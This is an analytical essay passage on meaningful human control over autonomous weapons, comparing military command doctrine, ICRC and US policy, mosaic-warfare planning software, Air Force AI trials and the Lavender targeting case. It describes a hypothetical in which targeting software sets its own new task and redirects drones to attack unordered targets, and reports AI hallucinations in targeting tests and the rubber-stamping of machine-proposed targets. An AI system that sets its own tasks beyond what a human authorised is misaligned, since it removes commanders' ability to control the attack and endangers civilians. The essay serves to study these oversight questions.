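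Command doesn't guarantee tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume the military is responsible, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires, so there is a responsibility gap even though the chain of command is complete. Command isn't strictly necessary either, because the person who satisfies the condition could be a designer.

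In this theory, a commander can also have meaningful control while committing a crime. If the commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law, and it does what the commander wanted, both conditions hold and the commander is culpable.

### Control over effects

In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that the law requires human control over a weapon's effects, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage of its use. It reasoned from existing rules that the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires an attacker to be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and that judging proportionality requires anticipating those effects. Control over effects therefore means being able to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does in a given attack.

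An artillery crew can have meaningful human control even though nobody steers a shell in flight. The crew knows roughly where the shell will land and how far its fragments will travel, and an observer has checked who is there. This is indirect control, which works through limits and measures set beforehand. With direct control, a person acts on the weapon while it operates, for example by redirecting a drone or calling it back.

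Autonomous weapons make indirect control harder. The ICRC (2026) warned in a position paper that users cannot determine in advance who or what these weapons will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC (2021) had earlier recommended combining both kinds of control, with limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

Some measures change a weapon's surroundings rather than the weapon itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under human control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists. In the valley, military police could close the road for half an hour before the drones arrive. They would have no authority to direct the drones or order the attack, but closing the road would reduce the number of civilians a mistake could kill.

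### The requirements compared with doctrine

The accounts share six requirements, although no two authors weight them the same way. The table compares these requirements with the military definitions of command and control.

| Requirement | What doctrine would call it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on the attack | Command | Deciding and giving orders is central to command in all the doctrines |
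| That person knows the target and the context | Mostly control | The US Army lists information as an element of control, and the Marine Corps describes control as feedback |
| A human limits the time and area | Both | A commander orders the limits, and the US Army calls a boundary a control measure |
| A human can intervene | Mostly control | Stopping a weapon takes current reports and a working link, although the decision to stop it belongs to command |
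| A human answers for the result | Command | Responsibility comes with authority, though Australian doctrine attaches some of it to control as well |
| The weapon is tested and predictable | Neither | Engineers, testers and lawyers do most of this work before a commander receives the weapon |

Command fully covers two of the six requirements, the decision and the responsibility. Both are important, and diplomats have sometimes talked as if they were the whole standard. The ICRC (2019) described states as having agreed that "human responsibility – or control" must remain over weapon systems and the use of force. Anyone who uses "responsibility" and "control" interchangeably means something close to command.

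The other four requirements fit the claim less well. A commander would normally set limits and demand information, but success depends on sensors, radio links, staff work and the behaviour of the weapon. Another doctrine would change the classification somewhat. Pigeau and McCann, for instance, count equipment as part of control, which would move the tested weapon out of the "neither" row. Under their definitions, even more of the diplomatic standard would count as control in the military sense, which would weaken the claim further.

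More basically, command is a position that an officer holds even when the intelligence is wrong and the radios have failed, whereas a person may or may not achieve meaningful human control in each attack.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a definition of control based entirely on the effect of a commander's orders. As Amoroso and Tamburrini present it, a commander has control over an outcome if there is an order the commander can give that would make the outcome occur in all relevantly similar situations, and without which it would not occur in any of them. Whether an order has that effect depends on the weapon and the battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that commanders can be confident of having such control only if they know that the actual situation resembles the one they planned for. They often can't know this in a cluttered battle, with civilians moving about and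 enemy machines reacting to the drones.

The claim that diplomats' "control" means soldiers' "command" is therefore about one-third right if each requirement counts equally. More accurately, the diplomatic standard includes command over each attack and adds conditions for exercising it well. It also leaves out much of what soldiers mean by command, such as leadership, discipline and morale.

### Responsible command in law

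International law also uses "command" and "control" together, but for a different purpose. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires armed forces to be "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". Lawyers call this responsible command. The treaty also requires commanders to prevent and report violations by members of the forces "under their command" and by "other persons under their control". Control is broader than command here because it covers people outside the commander's own forces but within the commander's power.

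Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under the commander's "effective command and control, or effective authority and control". The second phrase covers people who have real power over forces without a formal command, such as some militia leaders, and the article uses it again for civilian superiors. Commanders are responsible only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

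"Effective" in this article, like "meaningful" in the Geneva standard, excludes authority that exists only on paper. A general whose troops have mutinied may still hold the title of commander but lack effective control, because the general can no longer prevent their crimes or have them punished. The legal test differs from the Geneva standard in that it concerns power over people rather than what happens in an attack.

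Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, proposes in *Command Responsibility* to define meaningful human control as the control necessary for responsible command. He argues that a commander's legal duties have always depended on controlling the operation as a whole, not on pulling every trigger. He concludes that designers should build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and place of its operation, and effectively investigate the causes of any unexpected action.

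He illustrates this with a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander could use it only on stretches of road far from towns and only at hours with little civilian traffic, and could set up roadblocks. Helicopters with human pilots would cover the towns. Closer to the towns, the commander might need to add no-fire areas or have a human approve or supervise each attack. If enemy jamming could cut the link to the supervisor, the commander would decide in advance whether the weapon should carry on or stop.

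The proposal is practical because it turns a vague standard into things that engineers can build and commanders can check, and because it allows control to vary with the danger to civilians. Miller treats control as the means and responsible command as the end, so the proposal doesn't show that control and command are the same. His minimum is also lower than that of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would require a human to choose each target by default. And since command responsibility applies at every level up to the head of state, it doesn't by itself put a human at the tactical level, which Roff and Moyes demand.

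### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Courts and treaty writers developed command responsibility for human subordinates, who, unlike drones, can understand an order, refuse an unlawful one, commit a crime and go to prison. The doctrine normally starts from a subordinate's crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. If a drone's software misidentifies an ambulance as a radar vehicle, civilians may die without any subordinate having committed a crime for which the commander could answer.

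Roff and Moyes raise this problem against a similar suggestion by the lawyer Geoffrey Corn, who wanted autonomous weapons to be subordinate to responsible command "like the soldier". They reply that he doesn't explain how to subordinate a system that is neither a moral nor a legal agent. They prefer to treat the weapon as a tool and hold its users responsible for what they do with it, if necessary by developing ideas such as recklessness, strict liability or dereliction of duty. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. If such an animal is badly trained or looked after, the handler can be at fault, but the animal isn't held responsible.

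Miller doesn't answer the objection directly, but part of his proposal still holds because human subordinates will still launch the weapons. If a battalion keeps sending drones into a crowded town despite their known errors, its officers may be committing crimes, and the ordinary doctrine may apply to a brigade commander who learns of this and does nothing. Miller's three abilities also remain useful as design requirements, even if a court could never convict anyone on the theory that a drone was the subordinate.

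The duty to investigate is a weaker safeguard. Miller accepts that a commander may not be liable for a completely unforeseeable action, but he thinks this can happen only once, because after that everyone knows about the fault. He compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected error. But unlike a single bomb, forty drones with the same software could all make the same error within minutes, before anyone has opened an investigation. Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets. Learned software can also fail in unfamiliar ways. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention image-recognition systems that mistook turtles for rifles in tests, and knowing about that mistake wouldn't necessarily help anyone predict the next one. Miller himself concludes that investigators will need AI whose reasons humans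 can review.

### Control spread over a targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, thinks participants in the debate look for control in the wrong place. Miller cites her argument that abstract ideas about human supervision have little value if they ignore how armed forces work. In practice, she argues, control over an attack is spread across a targeting process rather than held by one operator at one moment. In NATO's process, commanders set objectives, staff identify and study possible targets, and planners compare weapons. A commander then approves the plan and assigns forces, a crew carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

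The pilot near the end of this process may do little that looks like control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot who attacks a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders have approved beforehand. The pilot didn't choose the target and relies on sensors and computers to find it. If meaningful control had to belong to the person who releases the bomb, many ordinary air strikes would lack it. Ekelhof's argument explains why they needn't, and suggests looking at what each participant contributes. It also makes the diplomatic standard look more like a whole command and control system than command alone.

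Others extend the process over a weapon's life cycle, from design to the investigation after an attack. Roff and Moyes divide human control into three layers: before, during and after the use of force. Designers decide how predictable a weapon will be, testers measure its error rates, and trainers teach crews when not to use it. If they do this work badly, a commander can't correct all of their mistakes just before an attack.

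The Dutch government and the legal scholar Mark Roorda drew a stronger conclusion from the targeting process. Under the Dutch "wider loop" approach, commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. Roorda argued, according to the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if no operator takes part in the final engagement. The philosophers agree that a person can be in control from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring a busy general to understand a complicated weapon doesn't make him or her able to.

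Amoroso and Tamburrini object that planning works much better for some targets than for others. If staff have mapped a military building, the decision to attack it may remain sound until the weapon arrives. But a weapon that searches for targets of opportunity will encounter situations that nobody assessed. The state still owes a duty of care to civilians in those situations, but none of its agents can influence what happens. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which presents the Red Cross view, responds similarly to the life-cycle version by arguing that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use. Although Roff and Moyes describe three layers of control, they agree, and treat control over the attack itself as the reason for wanting the other two.

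Dividing control among several people can therefore eliminate it. Suppose an engineer knows that the drones sometimes confuse weather radars with military ones, an intelligence officer knows that there is a weather station in the valley, and the brigade commander knows when the helicopters need to cross. Each does their job competently and approves one part of the plan, but if nobody puts the three facts together, nobody understands the attack's main danger. Article 36 allowed for information from many people and machines, but required it to "coalesce" at some point where a human could make an informed judgement. A ten-minute briefing before launch might be enough if it includes the engineer's warning and the commander can still exclude the weather station or cancel the attack.

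## What happens when a human commands and a machine controls?

"Human command and machine control" is part of a plan for a future American force. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed it in *Mosaic Warfare* at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. The study builds on a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which also paid for the study.

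Mosaic warfare would replace some large units, which carry their own sensors, weapons and command posts, with many smaller ones that can combine in different ways. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. An enemy would find it harder to predict what such a force would do, but a human staff would also find it harder to keep track of all the units. Clark and colleagues therefore give most of the coordination to software.

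### Who enters, proposes and approves

The commander first decides on an overall approach that fits the intent of higher commanders, then enters the tasks into a computer along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software lists the forces in radio contact, and the commander chooses which of them it may use.

The software then runs a kind of auction. It sends each unit a request for help, and the units "bid" with data such as their distance from the operation, capabilities and physical condition. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app, which looks for a driver who has a suitable car and can arrive quickly. After simulating different combinations, the software proposes one or more courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Each plan sets out which units will carry out each task, their tactics and their movements.

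The commander and staff check the plans against their strategy and their orders from higher command. If none is acceptable, the commander changes the tasks and runs the software again. Once the commander chooses a plan, human staff send out the orders, although Clark and colleagues expect the software to take over this step later.

For the attack in the valley, the brigade commander might tell the software to silence the radars by dawn, make no strikes near the bridge and hold five of the forty drones in reserve. The software might offer a quick plan that risks many drones and a slower one that begins with a feint.

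"Control" here includes both keeping vehicles apart and building kill chains, in which the software pairs sensors that find targets with weapons that hit them. How much the software decides depends on how the commander words the task. If the task is to destroy three radars that the staff has located, humans have picked the targets, but if it is to suppress the valley's air defences, the software or the drones may pick them. Both tasks fit the description "human command and machine control", but they differ greatly under meaningful human control (MHC).

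Clark and colleagues limit their software to predicting how well a plan would carry out tasks that a human has defined. They contrast this with a system that would choose the tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plan.

### When communications fail

Armed forces usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a radio network to match. Clark and colleagues instead fit command to the communications available, because they expect enemies to jam them. When links fail, software divides the force into cells, each under a commander who can still reach its units. It tries to keep related tasks under one commander and each cell small enough to manage. Junior officers, who have little or no planning staff, rely on the software for plans. Units that lose contact carry on with their tasks and avoid getting in each other's way by using their own sensors and predicting what the others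 are doing.

Suppose jamming cuts the brigade commander off from 25 of the 40 drones, but a captain on a nearby ridge can still reach them. The software would put those 25 under the captain. A human would still be in command, but software would have decided which officer commands which weapons, a decision that armies normally treat as an exercise of command. The captain may also know nothing about the refugees on the bridge, and the jamming might block the information needed to judge the attack.

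### The wargames

CSBA tested the scheme in three wargames set in about 2035. American forces had to evacuate civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and support its government, confront a regional power that was attacking US allies, and break up a network of enemy radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. The games compared two American teams with roughly equal forces overall. The traditional team used a projection of the Pentagon's existing plans and relied on human planners. The mosaic team had smaller, more numerous units, and its planners used a simplified version of the control software, which offered three plans each turn. Both teams faced a scripted enemy rather than a live opponent. Referees could adjust the script, and a computer model calculated the results.

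The mosaic team planned faster than the traditional team and carried out more actions at once. In the third game, the hardest, only the mosaic team reached its objective. It lost more units, but the equipment it lost cost less than a third as much.

These results don't isolate the effect of machine control, because the mosaic team had different forces and more people as well as the software. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional team might have planned faster with a simulation tool. They also assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of logistics, communications, AI and autonomy. Without a live enemy, they couldn't test whether the mosaic force's complexity would confuse an opponent.

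How the participants treated the software's plans matters more for human control. They tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". A participant who disliked all three plans could only change the task and try again, because the rules did not let anyone build a plan by hand. The teams also focused on a single score that combined a plan's predicted effectiveness with its fit to the commander's order. Some participants asked for details of how a proposed force would operate, which the simplified software couldn't provide.

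Clark and colleagues treat the quick acceptance as support for their hypothesis that commanders can come to trust such software, although they attribute the lack of scrutiny to the game's simplicity. From the point of view of MHC, the quick acceptance is a warning, because an officer who picks the highest of three scores has made a choice but may not know why the plan sends a particular drone to a particular place or who lives there. None of the study's five hypotheses concerned civilian harm or compliance with the law.

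### Trials since the study

Parts of this software now exist. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an Air Force demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries that included a decision aid for mission commanders. DARPA says the aid's developers adapted methods from e-commerce so that commanders could compare what land, sea and air forces could offer.

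More recently, the Air Force has compared software with human planners in experiments called DASH. In the second, in July 2025, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with similar accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. In DASH 3, Nellis Air Force Base reported, software drew up courses of action in under a minute, while humans took about 19 minutes. Of the best system's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The software also produced hallucinations, or plausible but false outputs, during the tests, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

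This speed makes human review the slow part of the process. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. Software would have to rank or discard most of them first, so the people who write the ranking rules influence the attack even if a commander makes the final choice.

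The Air Force has since combined tools from the first three experiments in a larger trial, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. An officer quoted by Air Force Reserve Command wants to move tools that pass such trials onto the classified networks crews would use in a war.

In January 2026, the Pentagon opened another programme, a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" by autonomous vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring organisations, wants officers to describe effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). This is close to what a commander enters in mosaic warfare.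 The contest has five phases, starting with software alone and ending with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination", DroneDJ (2026) reported. The Pentagon announced progress in November 2026 but will publish results only when the contest is over, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

OpenAI is a partner of two of the competing companies. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg Government that its technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). The Decoder mentions defence officials who want to limit generative AI to translation. But translation can affect who gets hurt. If a commander tells the drones to stay clear of the bridge, software has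 to turn "clear" into a distance, and 50 metres would produce a very different attack from 500.

Companies have also shown software that runs more of the attack. In June 2026, Shield AI announced a test in Oklahoma with drones from two manufacturers. The system had only a general mission plan before take-off. In flight, the software changed the drones' courses and reassigned targets among them without human intervention, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Scout AI released footage in which, according to NextGen Defense, a human issues an order and the software confirms it and carries out the attack. In the footage, ground vehicles move into hidden positions and launch drones, which search for the target until one of them strikes it.

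### One commander, forty drones, ten minutes

Suppose the brigade commander has 40 drones, each of which can make one strike, and ten minutes to deal with 60 possible air-defence radars. Of these, 54 are real and six are something else, such as weather radars. The table compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Human attention | Judged by doctrine | Judged by MHC |
|---|---|---|---|
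| A human approves each engagement | Ten seconds per object | A human commands and does much of the controlling | Met only if ten seconds is enough to judge the target |
| A human approves a plan with fixed targets | A minute per object, before launch | A human commands and software controls | Mostly met, if the targets are unlikely to change |
| A human sets an area and target types, and the weapons choose | One decision for the whole attack | A human commands and software controls | Disputed |
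| Software changes the mission midway | None for the new attack | A human holds command, but nobody ordered the new attack | Not met for the new attack |

If the commander must approve each engagement, checking 60 objects for ten seconds each takes the whole ten minutes and leaves no time to answer the radio or ask a question. If one object appears every ten seconds, spending 30 seconds on one puts every later decision 20 seconds behind, and the last two objects get no decision before time runs out. Giving each object a full minute would take six officers.

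By doctrine, the human is clearly in command, although few armies would want a brigade commander to spend a battle this way. Whether the human has meaningful control depends largely on what the screen shows. Ten seconds might be enough to recognise a weather radar if the commander has a live picture, a map of civilian sites and the software's reason for flagging the object. A commander who sees only an icon and a button is pressing "fire" whenever a light comes on, which is the situation Article 36 warned about.

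**Approving a plan.** If reconnaissance has found the 60 objects beforehand, officers can spend a minute on each. They remove the six false radars and the 14 least important real ones, and the commander approves the remaining 40. Software then assigns a drone to each target. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to pair 40 drones with 40 targets, so no human could compare them all, and the choice has little moral importance if the drones are identical.

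This fits the doctrinal division between command and control well. It also fits the diplomatic standard well, because a human has judged every target. By the Geneva chair's explanation, weapons that can attack only targets identified this way wouldn't count as lethal autonomous weapon systems. The main risk is outdated information. If each target has an independent 5% chance of changing in some important way before the drone arrives, the chance that at least one of the 40 has changed is about 87%. A recent picture of each site and a way to cancel individual strikes would reduce this risk.

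**Setting an area and target types.** The commander authorises strikes on air-defence radars in the valley for ten minutes, and the drones choose which objects to hit. By doctrine, these limits are control measures and the commander is clearly in command. But nobody has looked at the individual objects. If the software can't tell the six false radars from the real ones and the drones strike 40 of the 60 objects at random, they will hit four false ones on average.

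Accounts of meaningful human control differ on this case. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably consider a whole valley too large an area. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it if the commander knew the valley well and the weapon had passed realistic tests. The Red Cross would probably accept air-defence radars as a target type, but would also ask about nearby civilians and whether someone could still intervene.

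**Changing the mission.** After five minutes, with 20 drones left, the software detects missile launchers driving out of the valley. It calculates that destroying them would help the helicopters more than hitting the remaining radars, so it sends all 20 drones over the ridge to attack the launchers. A lieutenant who did this might be praised for understanding the commander's intent or disciplined for exceeding orders, but software can't answer to a superior in either way. Pigeau and McCann reserve command for humans, so by their definition nobody commanded the second attack. The attack also goes beyond the design of Clark and colleagues, because the software set its own task.

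MHC gives a clearer answer, because no human decided to attack the launchers or considered who lives beyond the ridge. Roff and Moyes require a new human order before a weapon moves from one attack to another. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an analysis based on the Marine Corps manual, likewise expects a human to remain "on the loop" for decisions, even as automation changes how forces observe and act. Clark and colleagues offer a safer alternative, in which units can report back when an unexpected enemy appears. The drones could circle while the commander takes a minute to consider the new targets. If jamming made that impossible, they could follow an instruction given before launch, either to continue with the radars or to stop.

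Some changes in flight leave the mission the same, such as when a drone crashes and another takes over its approved target. Shield AI's software may have done only this when it moved targets between drones. The commander needs to decide again when a change would add a target, extend the area or the time limit, or increase the expected harm to civilians.

### How listeners misread the phrase

"Human command" identifies who had authority over an attack and who must answer for the result, which covers two of the six requirements of MHC. In the valley, a human commands the drones whether the commander checks every target or only sets an area and a target type, and still commands them after the software has sent half of them over the ridge. The phrase therefore leaves open whether anyone knew what the drones would hit or could have stopped them. This is a problem for proposals to rename the standard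 after command, since a diplomat who hears "human command" may conclude that a human has judged the attack.

Announcements about drone software can encourage this mistake. The headline in Newsroom America uses "command" for one operator's role over a mixed fleet, and a Navy SEAL quoted in the article says the program puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". Reports on similar products use "control". Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes drones working together "under the control of a single operator", and its *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* refers to "single-operator control". Readers can't tell from either word who picks the targets. Donovan set a more useful goal when he said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Testers could check this by pausing an exercise and asking the operator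 what each group of drones was about to do.

Other listeners hear "machine control" and conclude that humans have lost control. When software pairs 40 drones with 40 approved targets, it controls the drones in the US Army's sense, but humans have already chosen the targets. A rule against machine control in this sense would ban even software that only keeps drones from colliding. InternetUA promised in a headline to explain why the operator was no longer needed, but in the same article it expected soldiers to keep giving tasks to whole fleets of drones.

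Routing can still matter morally. Suppose ten of the drones carry larger warheads, and the software sends one to a radar beside an apartment block because that drone can get there two minutes sooner. The expected harm to civilians is now higher, so the commander's proportionality assessment may no longer hold even though the target is the same. Officers could prevent this by approving each target with a maximum warhead size and a time window. The software could then pair drones and targets freely within those limits.

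### Lavender

A person may also approve every target without controlling much. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine with the Israeli outlet Local Call, describes such a case in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools.

According to these officers, the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members, then searched for them in the rest of the population. The head of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 had described a similar machine in a book, where suspicious features included frequently changing phones and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The number of targets depended on the threshold score the army chose. At its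 peak, the officers said, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The sources said the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, officers checked only that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. One officer, identified as B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

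This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone. The officers knew that such errors happened. If the error rate in the sample applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The real figure would have varied with the threshold.

Some officers defended the method. One argued that the army had no time to investigate every junior militant during a war. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s point about bias is a serious argument for relying on the machine, but it doesn't support the claim that the person approving the machine's output exercises judgment.

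The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the account. It told the Guardian that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each target. It gave +972 a similar answer, calling such software "auxiliary tools". In an earlier statement, quoted in an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database, it had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

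*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle the dispute between the military and the officers without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what happens after the machine has first processed the data. Both accounts may be right about the checks, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But they directly contradict each other on whether the software rated people as likely militants.

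Humans commanded in both accounts according to doctrine, since officers authorised the strikes and superiors set the policy. Lavender also wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon in the Geneva talks, because it marked people and others carried out the attacks. But the two accounts imply very different degrees of MHC. If analysts examined each target independently, Lavender may have been little more than a search tool. If they only listened for a man's voice, they lacked the information that Article 36 and most later definitions of MHC require. A careful commander who approved 40 radar targets from a good plan would have had far more control than those analysts.

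Records of what evidence analysts opened, how long they spent on it and how often they rejected a target could show which account is more accurate. A low rejection rate wouldn't prove that approval was a formality, because the software might rarely be wrong. A better test would be to insert known errors into the recommendations during an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. The six false radars in the valley could serve this purpose.

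## Why does the United States prefer "judgment" to "control"?

The Pentagon set the American standard in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, the year before Article 36 published the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

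The January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this standard. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision and had earlier written on MHC with Scharre, called it "not a major policy change". He wanted to clarify the language because many people had misread it as banning autonomous weapons or requiring a "human in the loop". Before the revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had pointed out that the phrase never appears in the department's policy.

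On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a further revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary whether anyone had analysed the risks of such a quick rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then close their bases to American forces. An enemy could also provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

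The 90 days ended on 3 September. The legal site Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but this doesn't guarantee a public announcement. For now, the 2023 wording is the one to use.

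### What the directive demands

The directive's best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but it doesn't oblige people to exercise it in each attack. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive's technical demands are closer to the diplomatic standard of meaningful human control (MHC) than the word "judgment" suggests. All six requirements of MHC have some counterpart in the directive.

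| Requirement of MHC | What the directive provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on the attack | People who authorise the weapon's use must act with care and within the law | How many strikes one decision may cover |
| That person knows the target and the context | Training in the weapon's limits, and a display that trained operators can understand | How much the person must know about the place and who is in it |
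| A human limits the time and area | The weapon must keep to a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of commander and operator | How long and how large these may be |
| A human can intervene | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether anyone must watch the attack or stay in contact |
| A human answers for the result | Personnel remain responsible for the use of AI | Which person answers for a given attack |
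| The weapon is tested and predictable | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | What error rate is acceptable |

The forty drones could meet these demands. If tests showed that they recognise radars, stay in the valley and stop on time, officials could approve them for use with nobody watching. A weapon needs no further contact with an operator unless it can't keep to its limits, in which case it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing.

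Three senior officials would have to approve the drones before formal development, and three would have to approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so coordination software may not need the review. A program that assigns targets to other units' drones, for example, might not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore recommends treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that selects targets, as a weapon system.

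The directive calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It treats an operator's ability to intervene and end an engagement as the defining feature of one class, operator-supervised weapons, and permits autonomous weapons outside that class. Some accounts make the directive sound stricter. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), interpret it as requiring that commanders and operators be able to override a weapon when necessary.

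### Judging an attack and controlling a machine

A commander exercises judgment over the use of force by deciding whether the radars are worth attacking, whether drones are the right weapon, and whether the danger to the refugees is acceptable. The Congressional Research Service describes this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The commander can do all of this before the drones are unpacked. Control of the machine concerns what happens after launch, such as whether the drones keep to their limits and respond to a signal.

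A person can have control without judgment, or judgment without control. A technician at a joystick has close control of a drone but exercises little judgment if an officer dictates every turn over the radio. B., the Israeli officer who felt like a stamp of approval, could presumably have rejected any of Lavender's targets, but by his own account he contributed no judgment. His case is a good argument for the American term, because someone who approves a machine's proposals without thinking about them exercises no judgment, even with the power to reject them.

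"Judgment" is also closer than "control" to what soldiers call command, since deciding is central to command in all the doctrines. An American officer might read "human control" in a treaty, but not "human judgment", as covering the work of regulating and coordinating forces, which the Pentagon is trying to hand to software.

The US government has no general objection to the word "control", however. The White House memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". That is close to what the ICRC would call direct control. The same memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise "authority, direction, and control", so it uses the word for power over subordinates as well as machines. American diplomats do resist an international rule about how much control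 humans must keep.

### The case made in Geneva

The United States explained its choice of words in an August 2018 paper for the GGE. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. For example, a drone's navigation may need almost no human judgment, while its choice of target needs a great deal.

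An earlier American paper, from March 2018, argued on humanitarian grounds that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a rule requiring manual control could lead to more civilian deaths.

American delegates have since relied on three other arguments, according to Mako and Al-Thani's Lieber Institute article:

- Existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, so states don't need a new standard.
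- Fixed standards would put a force at a disadvantage against enemies who don't accept them.
- Humans stay accountable throughout a weapon's life, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it, and lawyers review the weapon before it reaches the field.

The argument from context is partly right, since situations differ in how much human control they allow. A system that defends against incoming drones may leave no time for deliberation, whereas a weapon circling over a city may leave plenty. But these differences don't rule out a minimum level of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini let the level of control vary with the weapon while keeping a strict default. The draft that the Americans opposed also allowed for variation, since it asked for "context-appropriate" judgement and control.

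The argument about unscrupulous enemies is too broad, because it would count equally against the rule of proportionality, which the United States accepts even when its enemies ignore it.

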